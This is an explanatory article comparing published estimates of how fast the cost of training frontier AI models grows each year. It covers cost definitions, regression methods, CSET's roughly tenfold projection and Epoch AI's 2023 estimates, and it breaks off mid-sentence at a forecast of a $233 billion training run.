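# Published estimates of how fast frontier AI training costs grow each year

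## What a growth rate of training cost measures

Training an AI model means running a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. The calculation takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for itself. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier models are among the largest by training compute when they are released, and they have become expensive to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware use and electricity for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million.

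Several groups have estimated how fast the cost of training frontier AI models grows, with results from about 1.6 times to about 10 times per year. The most cited estimate, 2.4 times, comes from Cottier and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. If a frontier training run costs $40 million today, a frontier run five years later would cost $420 million at 1.6 times per year, $3.2 billion at 2.4 times and $4 trillion at 10 times. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as a cost and which models it included.

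### The final training run

Nearly all of these rates measure the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data, failed attempts and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings.

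Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller gap, with total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. But they counted the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu divided by all of a company's spending on research compute, including basic research not tied to a particular model.

Leaving out spending on compute other than final training runs affects a growth rate only if that spending's share of the total changes. If final runs stay at a tenth of research compute spending, both grow at the same rate. If the final runs' share shrinks, their growth rate understates growth in the total. Data on three companies, covering about a year each, are not enough to show which way the share is moving.

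### Three prices for the same run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, and each chip costs $30,000 with its share of servers and networking. (These figures are invented.) There are three common ways to price that run:

- **Acquisition cost** is the full price of buying the cluster, here $300 million. The length of the run makes no difference to it.
- **Cloud-price cost** multiplies the chip-hours of training by a published hourly rent. Ten thousand chips for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours, so at $2 an hour the run costs $43 million.
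- **Amortized cost** is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with energy added. If the cluster loses 8 percent of its value in those 90 days, the run costs $24 million plus electricity.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times their amortized figure. Their cloud-price estimates were, on average, about twice their amortized ones. Acquisition cost better indicates who can afford to enter the field, while amortized cost better reflects the economics of a developer that will reuse its cluster. Cloud prices are public and cover buildings, cooling and maintenance staff, which is why *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), relied on them. But they tend to overstate the cost for a developer that owns its chips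 or has negotiated a private deal.

A method that doubles the cost estimate for every model does not change the growth rate, because it raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. Two methods give different growth rates only when the ratio between their estimates changes over time. This happens if training runs get longer over the years, because running the same cluster for twice as long doubles the cloud-price cost and roughly doubles the amortized cost but does not change the acquisition cost.

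### Fitting a line to costs

Analysts usually estimate a growth rate from a list of costs with log-linear regression. When costs multiply by the same factor every year, their logarithms rise in a straight line. The analyst therefore takes the base-10 logarithm of each cost, plots it against the release date, and fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

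| Model | Release (1 January) | Cost | Base-10 log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | $1 million | 6.00 |
| B | 2020 | $8 million | 6.90 |
| C | 2021 | $5 million | 6.70 |
| D | 2022 | $7 million | 6.85 |
| E | 2023 | $85 million | 7.93 |

The average release date is 2021, so the models sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the middle. To get the slope, multiply each logarithm by its distance from the middle, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10:

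slope = (−2 × 6.00 − 1 × 6.90 + 0 × 6.70 + 1 × 6.85 + 2 × 7.93) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.38

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so this line rises by 0.38 OOM per year. Raising 10 to the power of the slope gives the yearly multiple. Since 10^0.38 is 2.4, the fitted cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. The doubling time is the base-10 logarithm of 2 divided by the slope, 0.301 ÷ 0.38, which is 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months. The same steps convert any other rate.

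| Times per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 17.7 months |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 months |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Publishers mix doubling times and yearly multiples, and rounding can make one estimate look like two. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a doubling time of eight months, equivalent to 2.8 times per year, but the text below it gives the rate as 2.4 times per year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) gave a doubling time of roughly 10 months, or about 2.3 times per year, which is close to Epoch AI's 2.4.

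### A rate without any cost data

A growth rate of cost can also come from two other trends, one in training compute and one in the price of computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) rests on this relation:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilization × hardware lifetime)

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice, and hardware lifetime is how long the developer keeps a chip before replacing it. Epoch AI held utilization at 35 percent and lifetime at two years for every model. Both numbers are rough, but an error in a constant shifts all costs by the same factor and cancels out of the growth rate. What remains is

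growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

or, in orders of magnitude, where division becomes subtraction,

OOM per year of cost = OOM per year of compute − OOM per year of price-performance.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 per year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of 3.4 times per year, or 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53 OOM. The dashboard's own figure for training cost is 3.5 times per year. The comparison is approximate because the two inputs cover different periods. The chip figure is also in constant 2025 dollars, so the 3.4 is growth after inflation.

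*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) was an early use of this method. It combined a 3.5-month doubling time for the compute of the largest experiments with computing prices that fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or about 5 to 8 times per year. The calculation mixes up two units. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, so it grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude per year, but Carey's footnote subtracts the price trend from 0.97 instead of 1.03. The corrected figure is tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, or about 6 to 9 times per year. Lohn and Musser also projected costs from a compute trend and assumed price changes, without fitting a line to the costs of actual models.

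The shortcut's weak point is its assumption that everything else stays constant. In a breakdown of compute growth, Epoch AI found that utilization had risen by a factor of about 1.1 per year among the 22 models with data. If that continued, it would lower the 3.4 above to just over 3. Growth rates estimated from different sets of models also may not multiply to the overall rate. In the same breakdown, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 per year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Their product is 3.6, but a direct fit to training compute gave 4.2. The shortfall arose because data on each factor were missing for different models, and it disappeared when Epoch AI used only models for which it knew all three.

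### The interval around a slope

Another five models from the same years would have given a somewhat different slope. A confidence interval puts a range on the slope to allow for this. The standard recipe, as in Penn State's *Confidence Interval for Slope*, is the slope plus or minus a multiplier times its standard error. The standard error, in the form that ENS-PSL teaches, is

standard error = scatter around the line ÷ (spread of the dates × √(n − 1))

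where n is the number of models. Costs that lie close to the line, a longer span of years and a larger sample all narrow the interval.

For the five invented models, the central estimate is 2.4 times per year, with a standard error of 0.125 OOM per year. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.67 OOM per year, or from 1.2 to 4.7 times per year. Forty models with the same scatter over the same dates would narrow it to about 2.0 to 2.8 times per year. Real data can produce an even wider interval. When Epoch AI fitted a compute trend to only the five flagship GPT models, it got 10.9 times per year with a 90 percent interval from 4.0 to 62.6, and set the result aside as too noisy.

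Many studies compute the interval by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. In its 2023 cost study, Epoch AI drew 1,000 random resamples of its list of models, fitted a line to each, and reported the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes.

If analysts repeatedly computed 90 percent confidence intervals from valid data and a correct statistical model, 90 percent of the intervals would contain the true growth rate. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 90 percent chance of lying inside any one interval, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as a common misreading. A single interval gives a range of growth rates that fit the data reasonably well, if the assumptions hold. For training costs, the assumptions are shaky. The AI models in the data are those with enough public information rather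 than a random sample, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different rule for choosing them would have been better. Greenland and colleagues also warn against comparing two studies by checking whether their intervals overlap, since two estimates can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals do overlap.

### Trend lines, pairs of models and records

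People often describe growth by picking two well-known models and dividing one cost by the other. In the invented data, the result depends heavily on which two are picked. From A to E, cost rose 85-fold in four years, or by a factor of 3.0 per year. From C to E it rose by a factor of 4.1 per year, and from B to D it fell. Each result is correct for its pair. A fitted line uses every model, so one unusual system affects it less, though an extreme one can still change its slope.

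A growth rate calculated from two models depends as much on the dates used as on the models' compute. Carey cites an OpenAI comparison in which AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. Carey allows six years between them, which gives growth of 8 times per year, but they were published five years apart, which gives more than 12. Some pairs do match the overall trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 in March 2023. That is growth of 4.5 times per year, within the range of 4 to 5 that Epoch AI recommended for frontier models generally, but showing that this pair was typical requires the full data set.

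The path of record-setting costs includes only models that were the most expensive yet, which in the invented data are A, B and E. A line through those three rises by a factor of 2.8 per year, compared with 2.4 for all five, but the path stays flat for three years before jumping more than tenfold. The real record has had a similar pause. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AlphaGo Zero remained the most expensive model, at an estimated $1.5 million, for about four years, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG cost $2.1 million. The record therefore rose about 9 percent a year, while training runs costing between $100,000 and $4 million became much more common.

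The record path is the relevant measure for predicting what the single most expensive run will cost next year, but it contains few points, and one outlier can leave it unchanged for years. As a compromise, Cottier and colleagues included models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. This keeps the sample near the top and leaves enough models for a regression, but outliers can still affect the result. When Epoch AI applied the same rule to training compute, including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master lowered the estimated growth rate since about 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times per year.

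## CSET's 2022 projection of roughly tenfold growth per year

The fastest published rate, about tenfold per year, comes from a 2022 CSET brief by Lohn and Musser on how much longer computing power could drive AI progress. They projected costs from the growth in training compute rather than fitting a line to training costs, using a growth rate OpenAI had published in 2018 and Google's cloud prices. They extended the trend until a single training run cost more than the annual GDP of the United States. They gave dates for this and other landmarks but no annual growth rate. Epoch AI derived a rate of about 1.0 order of magnitude per year in its 2023 cost study.

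### OpenAI's compute trend

The OpenAI analysis, by Amodei and Hernandez (2018), has the same title as the CSET brief, *AI and Compute*. It covers 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate how much. In their line of best fit, training compute doubles every 3.4 months.

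For most systems, OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" counted the operations in one pass through the network and multiplied by the number of passes. Where a system's paper lacked the details, it multiplied the number of chips by chip speed, training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33 percent. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days. (A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) "AI and Compute" aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three for each system, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

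AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. The revised doubling time is slightly shorter, which raises the yearly multiple from 10.8 to 11.5.

### From compute to dollars

Lohn and Musser estimated the training costs implied by the OpenAI trend using Google's TPU v3. At its advertised top speed, the chip takes about 57 hours to perform one petaFLOPS-day, which costs about $450 in cloud rental. GPT-3 needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which comes to $1.65 million. A model on the OpenAI trend at the end of 2021 would need just over one million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.

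These figures assume full utilization. Lohn and Musser put the practical ceiling at 30 to 50 percent, so a real run would have cost at least two to three times as much. They chose low prices to avoid exaggerating how soon the trend would become unaffordable, and they thought $4.6 million was a more accurate figure for GPT-3. The underestimate doesn't affect the growth rate because it is a constant factor.

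Falling hardware prices affect the projection, but Lohn and Musser found little sign of a fall in the years just before they wrote. Amazon's cloud GPU prices had not changed since at least 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5 percent more standard-precision computing per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Newer chips did train models two to three times faster than those of 2017, mostly by calculating with less precise numbers. Over four years, that speedup equals a doubling every two and a half to four years.

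They tested three assumptions about price-performance: no change, a doubling every four years, and a doubling every two years. For the middle case, the yearly multiples are:

compute: 2^(12 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 11.5

price-performance: 2^(1 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.19

cost: 11.5 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 9.7

In orders of magnitude, that is 1.062 − 0.075 = 0.987 per year. The same division gives the growth rates for the other two cases, shown here beside Lohn and Musser's dates.

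| Computing per dollar | Cost growth per year | Cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 11.5 times | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | 9.7 times | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | 8.2 times | May 2027 |

If US GDP grew 3 percent a year from its 2019 level, it would be about $26 trillion by June 2026, some 58,000 times the starting cost of $450 million. Growing by that factor takes 15.8 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take 54 months from the end of 2021, which matches the June 2026 date.

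Even the fastest price decline in the table delays the date when training cost passes GDP by less than a year, because compute grows much faster than price-performance. Lohn and Musser described much of the available price data as outdated or dubious, but this hardly affects their result. If computing per dollar doubled every year, cost would still grow by a factor of 5.8 per year and pass GDP before 2030. The result depends heavily on the compute growth rate, for which they used only one value.

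### A projection meant to fail

Lohn and Musser extended the trend to show that it had to end, not because they expected anyone to spend the US GDP on a training run. They compared the projected costs with those of expensive public projects. If prices stayed constant, one training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would match the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and a year of the Apollo program, about $450 billion when scaled to today's economy, by October 2024. They thought that spending even as much on one model as on the Higgs search was improbable in the near term, and concluded that the compute trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already.

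CSET reached a similar date by looking at the supply of chips. It estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. On the OpenAI trend, a model finished in December 2025 would need all of those chips running for three years. If the chip estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the limit would arrive only a year later. CSET also doubted that developers could keep spreading one model across more processors, because the chips spend a growing share of their time passing results to each other.

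Amodei and Hernandez had already written that cost would eventually constrain the trend, though they thought it could last several more years. Two months later, Carey estimated that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

The tenfold rate is how fast training costs would have grown if compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months. It was not CSET's forecast, because Lohn and Musser expected compute growth to slow. They advised US policymakers to put more weight on training and attracting researchers than on buying computing power.

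### The compute rate after 2017

Epoch AI objected to the starting cost as well as the growth rate. No known model published in 2021 had cost close to $450 million to train, and Epoch AI was 70 percent confident that the most expensive run of that year had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser replied by email that they had meant the figure to show that the growth was unsustainable, not to accurately estimate the highest cost in 2021. That is a fair account of their argument, which holds even if the starting cost is far off. But it also means that the $450 million shouldn't appear in a list of training cost estimates.

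Later models support the objection. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the projected cost at constant prices had passed $8 billion. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a follow-up brief for CSET, used OpenAI's figure of about $100 million for GPT-4. The compute projection was also too high. It reached one million petaFLOPS-days, or 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a year before GPT-4 came out. That amount of compute is about four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

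The excess came from extending OpenAI's measured growth rate past December 2017, when its data end. Doubling every 3.4 months for four more years multiplies compute by almost 18,000. Doubling every 5.6 months would multiply it by about 380, and the same calculation would then give a cost of roughly $10 million at the end of 2021 instead of $450 million.

Lohn and Musser reported two signs that growth might already be slowing. The trend predicted that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would use 20,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Nvidia's published plan for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) called for 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, which would have put it a year behind the trend if it had appeared in October 2021. Yet Lohn and Musser also wrote that compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, more or less uninterrupted,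 up to GPT-3, which their own figures don't support. They put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's. A 600,000-fold rise between September 2012 and May 2020 is a doubling every 4.8 months, or growth of 5.7 times per year.

Most of that rise had happened by 2017. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov estimated that a model on the trend line in 2021 would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. No such model existed, so Lyzhov concluded, months before the CSET brief was published, that the trend had ended.

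### A larger data set

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) provided a fuller correction a month after the CSET brief. It compiled training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems, chosen because they advanced the state of the art and were highly cited, historically important or widely used. Across the 98 models from 2010 to 2022, compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude per year (95 percent interval 0.6 to 0.7), doubling every 5.6 months.

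Sevilla and colleagues then checked whether OpenAI had measured wrongly. They fitted a line to the 31 models in their own data from September 2012 to December 2017, twice as many as OpenAI had used, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's figure was about right for its period, but it was also highly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, or growth of about 4 to 20 times per year.

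For the 62 models from December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Over the whole period from 2012, it was 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the earlier trend line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts twenty times lower, at 5 × 10^19. A single line through all the models therefore has to be flatter than both.

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the break. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large, company-funded models may have split off in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, in which case OpenAI had mixed two populations. They preferred the second explanation. Once they removed the very large models, the training compute of the rest doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it, with no slowdown. For the very large models, the doubling time rose from 3.0 months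 to 8.7. But they first picked these models by eye and set a numerical threshold afterwards, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

Two of DeepMind's Go systems account for much of the difference between OpenAI's 2018 growth trend and the slower one in data through 2022. A reader's comment on *Comparison to OpenAI’s AI and Compute*, a post based on an appendix to the paper, pointed out that AlphaGo Master used 22 times the compute of any earlier system in the data. AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. The two systems came at the end of OpenAI's 2018 data and made its trend steeper. In the data set that runs to 2022, they fall in the first half of the large-model period and make growth since then look slower. One of the paper's authors replied that they were also inclined to see the two systems as off-trend.

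### The cost rate with slower compute growth

Replacing the compute growth rate while keeping Lohn and Musser's four-year doubling time for price-performance gives much slower cost growth. With rounded figures, costs grow by 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62 OOM, or 4.2 times, per year. The more precise 5.6-month doubling time for compute equals 0.645 OOM per year, which gives cost growth of 3.7 times per year.

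| Compute trend | Doubling time | Compute growth per year | Cost growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 9.7 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI did a similar subtraction with a slightly faster price trend, 0.12 OOM per year across 470 GPUs, and got cost growth of 0.53 OOM per year, or 3.4 times. This is close to the rate it found by fitting a line to its own cost estimates.

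It is debatable which row should replace the tenfold figure. Lohn and Musser were writing about the most compute-intensive models, which favors the large-scale row. But that row is based on only 16 models, and its 95 percent interval for compute growth is 0.2 to 0.5 OOM per year. The all-models row is based on much more data, but most of its systems were far from the frontier.

The slower rates postpone Lohn and Musser's limit but do not remove it. Cost rises 100,000-fold in about five years if it grows 9.7 times per year, and in almost nine years if it grows 3.7 times. Epoch AI agreed that spending could not keep growing at recent rates for decades, but argued that a limit in the 2030s or 2040s has quite different policy implications than one in 2027.

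Data collected since then suggest that growth at the frontier slowed, but by less than the large-scale row implies. In a 2023 follow-up, Lohn considered only models with at least a tenth of the previous record holder's compute. A line with a downward bend fit them far better than a straight one. In 2024, with three times as many compute estimates as in 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1 times per year since 2010, a figure that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) repeats. For the ten largest models since about 2018, Epoch AI's rate was 4.2 times per year, or 3.3 with the two Go systems included. Under Lohn and Musser's middle price assumption, these rates imply that frontier training costs grew about 3.5 or 2.8 times per year, respectively.

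## Epoch AI's 2023 estimates for all systems and for the largest

CSET's tenfold rate was based on a compute trend that had already slowed. In January 2023, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI measured cost growth more directly, by estimating what 124 real systems had cost to train and fitting a line to the results. For all 124 systems, which appeared between June 2009 and July 2022, cost grew by 0.49 OOM per year, or about 3.1 times. For the largest systems since late 2015, it grew by 0.2 OOM per year, or about 1.6 times. The second rate is the lowest published estimate, in large part because of two Go-playing systems from 2017.

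### From training compute to hardware cost

The simplest formula charges a training run for the share of each chip's working life that it uses up:

hardware cost = (training time ÷ hardware lifetime) × number of chips × price per chip

Developers often don't publish the training time or the number of chips. Cottier therefore estimated each system's training cost by dividing its training compute by the compute that a dollar of hardware provides over its life, assuming 35 percent utilization and two years of continuous use for every system. The 35 percent is the midpoint of two rules of thumb, 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for all other systems.

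OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, on Nvidia V100 chips using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A V100 can perform at most 112 trillion operations per second. At 35 percent of that rate, a single chip would need 2.1 million hours to train the model. Cottier used a price of about $9,030 per chip, or $0.52 an hour over two years, which puts the cost of the run at $1.1 million. The often-quoted figure of $4.6 million assumes 25 percent utilization and a cloud rental price of $1.50 an hour.

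The formula leaves out electricity, networking equipment, staff and failed runs. Cottier estimated that the electricity for GPT-3 cost $167,000, or 15 percent of the hardware cost. Any single estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since utilization might be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent and a chip's working life from one to four years.

Such errors affect the growth rate much less. In each bootstrap resample, Cottier multiplied every system's compute by a random factor between one half and two, which moved the ends of the confidence interval by at most 0.01 orders of magnitude. Rising utilization would matter more, because assuming a constant 35 percent would then make cost growth look slightly too fast.

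### Two ways to price the chips

Cottier's first method estimates the price of computing at each system's publication date from a trend that Epoch AI had fitted to 470 GPUs, in which speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The method works for any system with a compute estimate, whatever chips its developers used. But it assumes that they bought average hardware on the day they published, when they actually bought particular chips months or years earlier.

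Epoch AI found a shorter price-performance doubling time of 2.07 years for 26 GPUs common in machine learning, and a longer one of 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Using either would shift Cottier's growth rate by only about 0.02 OOM per year.

The second method uses the price and speed of the GPU that trained each system. Cottier could identify the hardware for 78 of the 124 systems, and 48 of those used Nvidia GPUs. At least 25 systems used Google's TPUs, for which Cottier had no price data, so the method omits AlphaGo and most of Google's recent language models. Nvidia's prices were also uncertain, because the company publishes no list prices for its data-center chips and Cottier relied on press reports and expert estimates.

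| Systems | Chip price | Number of systems | OOM per year (90% interval) | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Average GPU trend | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 3.2 |
| All | Actual Nvidia GPU | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2.8 |
| All | Both methods combined | | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 3.1 |
| Large-scale | Average GPU trend | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Large-scale | Actual Nvidia GPU | 6 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6 |

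All costs are in 2020 dollars, so these growth rates are adjusted for inflation. The combined figure is a weighted mixture of the first two rows, and weights proportional to sample size would give 0.49. It shouldn't count as a third estimate, because the 48 systems are among the 124.

The gap between 0.51 and 0.44 comes from the smaller sample, not from the prices. Cottier checked this by applying the average price trend to the same 48 systems, and the slope was the same as with actual prices. Using actual prices raised the estimated costs to about twice those from the first method. Nvidia's data-center chips delivered about 2.5 times less computing per dollar than the general trend, while its consumer chips followed it. On average the difference stayed roughly constant, so it did not change the slope.

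So using real prices made the individual cost estimates more believable but added no new information about growth. Cottier trusted the second method more for the cost of a given system and the first more for the growth rate, but expected that more data might make the second method more trustworthy for growth too.

### How AlphaGo flattens the line for the largest systems

Cottier took the large-scale category from Sevilla and colleagues, who counted a system as large-scale if its compute, on a log scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. After looking at the plot, Cottier added five newer systems, including Google's language models PaLM and Minerva.

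The exact threshold hardly affects the estimate. When Sevilla and colleagues lowered it to 0.54, the category grew from 20 systems to 32 and the doubling time of compute rose from 10.3 months to 11.6. After subtracting the price trend, that corresponds to a drop in cost growth from 1.7 to 1.6 times per year. But every version of the category included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

These two systems date from near the start of the period and cost far more than others of that time. By the first method, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in October 2017, 5,000 times (3.7 orders of magnitude) the value on the trend line for all systems. PaLM, at $3.2 million in 2022, was only 50 times the trend value. In a least-squares fit, high points in the early years raise the left end of the line and so reduce its slope.

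More realistic prices could make the problem worse. An outside estimate based on cloud prices put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, because the TPUs that generated its practice games rented for about 20 times as much as a GPU. Similar estimates for PaLM ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. On these figures, the cost of the largest runs fell between 2017 and 2022. Cottier thought all these estimates were at least double what a developer with its own chips would pay, but he also thought $1.5 million was probably too low for AlphaGo Zero.

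Sevilla and colleagues tested how the two systems affect the trend in record-setting compute. The record since 2016 doubled every 8.5 months with them included. Excluding them shortens the doubling time to 7.5 months and brings the points much closer to the fitted line. These figures come from their table; their text describes a larger change, from a doubling time of about a year. After adjusting for the GPU price trend, the table's figures imply that costs grew by about 2.0 and 2.3 times per year. Neither estimate is precise, because the two fits use only seven and nine systems, but both are above 1.6.

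Some of the remaining difference comes from rounding. Cottier reported the large-scale rate to one significant figure because the sample was small. The unrounded slope was about 0.25 orders of magnitude per year, with a 90 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.34, or growth of almost 1.8 times per year.

The estimate from six systems adds almost nothing. Cottier included it for completeness and advised against using it. The published endpoints of its fitted line, $200 in September 2016 and $70,000 in May 2022, can't be right, since they would imply growth of 0.45 OOM per year. They also don't fit the costs, since Google's translation system GNMT, which appeared in September 2016, cost an estimated $300,000.

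Cottier recognized that the early outliers were the main reason for the slow rate but still concluded that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly than spending in general. The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because they cover different periods. The rate of 0.51 OOM per year for all systems is measured from 2009, while the large-scale rate is measured from late 2015. From September 2015 on, the rate for all systems was 0.44, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.61. That is about 0.19 above the unrounded large-scale rate of 0.25, a much smaller gap than the 0.31 between the headline figures. The two intervals also overlap, so these data don't establish that spending on the largest systems grew more slowly, though it may well have.

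If growth did slow for the largest systems, the reasons may have been temporary. Sevilla and colleagues suggested the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many processors, and limited budgets. They also suggested that companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them, in which case missing data would partly explain the slowdown.

### Why the slow line has to bend

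Whatever its cause, a slower rate for the largest systems can't last, because the average system would eventually cost more than the large ones. In mid-2022, Cottier's fitted line was at $80,000 for all systems and about $1 million for large-scale systems, a gap of 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOM). The first line rises by 0.51 OOM per year and the second by 0.25, so the gap shrinks by 0.26 OOM per year and would close in about four years, in the second half of 2026.

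Cottier's projections for the start of 2030 fall past this point. They are $500 million for an average milestone system (90 percent interval $90 million to $3 billion) and $80 million for a large-scale one ($6 million to $700 million). Systems count as large-scale only if they are far above the average, so the two projections cannot both be right. Spending had to start growing faster for the largest systems or more slowly for the rest.

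For this reason, the rate of 1.6 times per year at best describes 2015 to 2022. It gives little information about later years unless general growth also falls to about that rate.

### Changing the dates

Cottier repeated the regressions for all systems over several shorter periods, with one boundary at September 2015, when the large-scale category begins. For the first method, Cottier also ran a fit starting on October 20, 2017, which is late enough to exclude every version of AlphaGo.

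| Chip price | Period | Number of systems | OOM per year (90% interval) | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average GPU trend | 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 3.2 |
| Average GPU trend | 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) | 3.5 |
| Average GPU trend | September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) | 2.8 |
| Average GPU trend | October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80) | 3.8 |
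| Actual Nvidia GPU | 2009 to 2022 | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2.8 |
| Actual Nvidia GPU | 2009 to August 2015 | 9 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 6.9 |
| Actual Nvidia GPU | September 2015 to 2022 | 39 | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55) | 2.2 |

Under the first method, moving the start date from September 2015 to October 2017 removes only 18 of 101 systems but raises the estimated growth rate from 2.8 to 3.8 times per year. The 18 include the AlphaGo systems, so the outliers that flatten the trend for large-scale systems also affect the trend for all systems. This test doesn't isolate AlphaGo's effect, because it also drops every other system from those two years.

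Cottier considered the first method reasonably robust because its four rates range only from 0.44 to 0.58 and their intervals mostly overlap. That is fair for the period as a whole, but the intervals for recent growth are wide. The one for October 2017 onward runs from 2.2 to 6.3 times per year.

Starting the data in September 2015 keeps 101 of the 124 systems but makes the first method's interval almost three times as wide. Cottier attributed this to the wider range of costs in later years, when cheap academic systems appeared alongside very expensive corporate ones. The shorter time span also contributes.

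The second method's results were much less consistent between periods. Its early slope of 0.84 means growth of 6.9 times per year, which is three times the yearly growth factor for its late slope of 0.35, and the two intervals don't overlap. The early slope is based on only nine systems, too few to support such a high rate. Cottier gave it little weight and expected a larger sample to close most of the gap between the two periods. But the same nine systems also help determine the full-period slope of 0.44, so that slope is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

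### A $233 billion training run in 2032 or 2047

The choice between the two growth rates matters most in long-range forecasts. Cottier asked when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. The calculation starts from Minerva, the most expensive system in the data at $3.27 million in mid-2022, and divides the remaining orders of magnitude by the growth rate:

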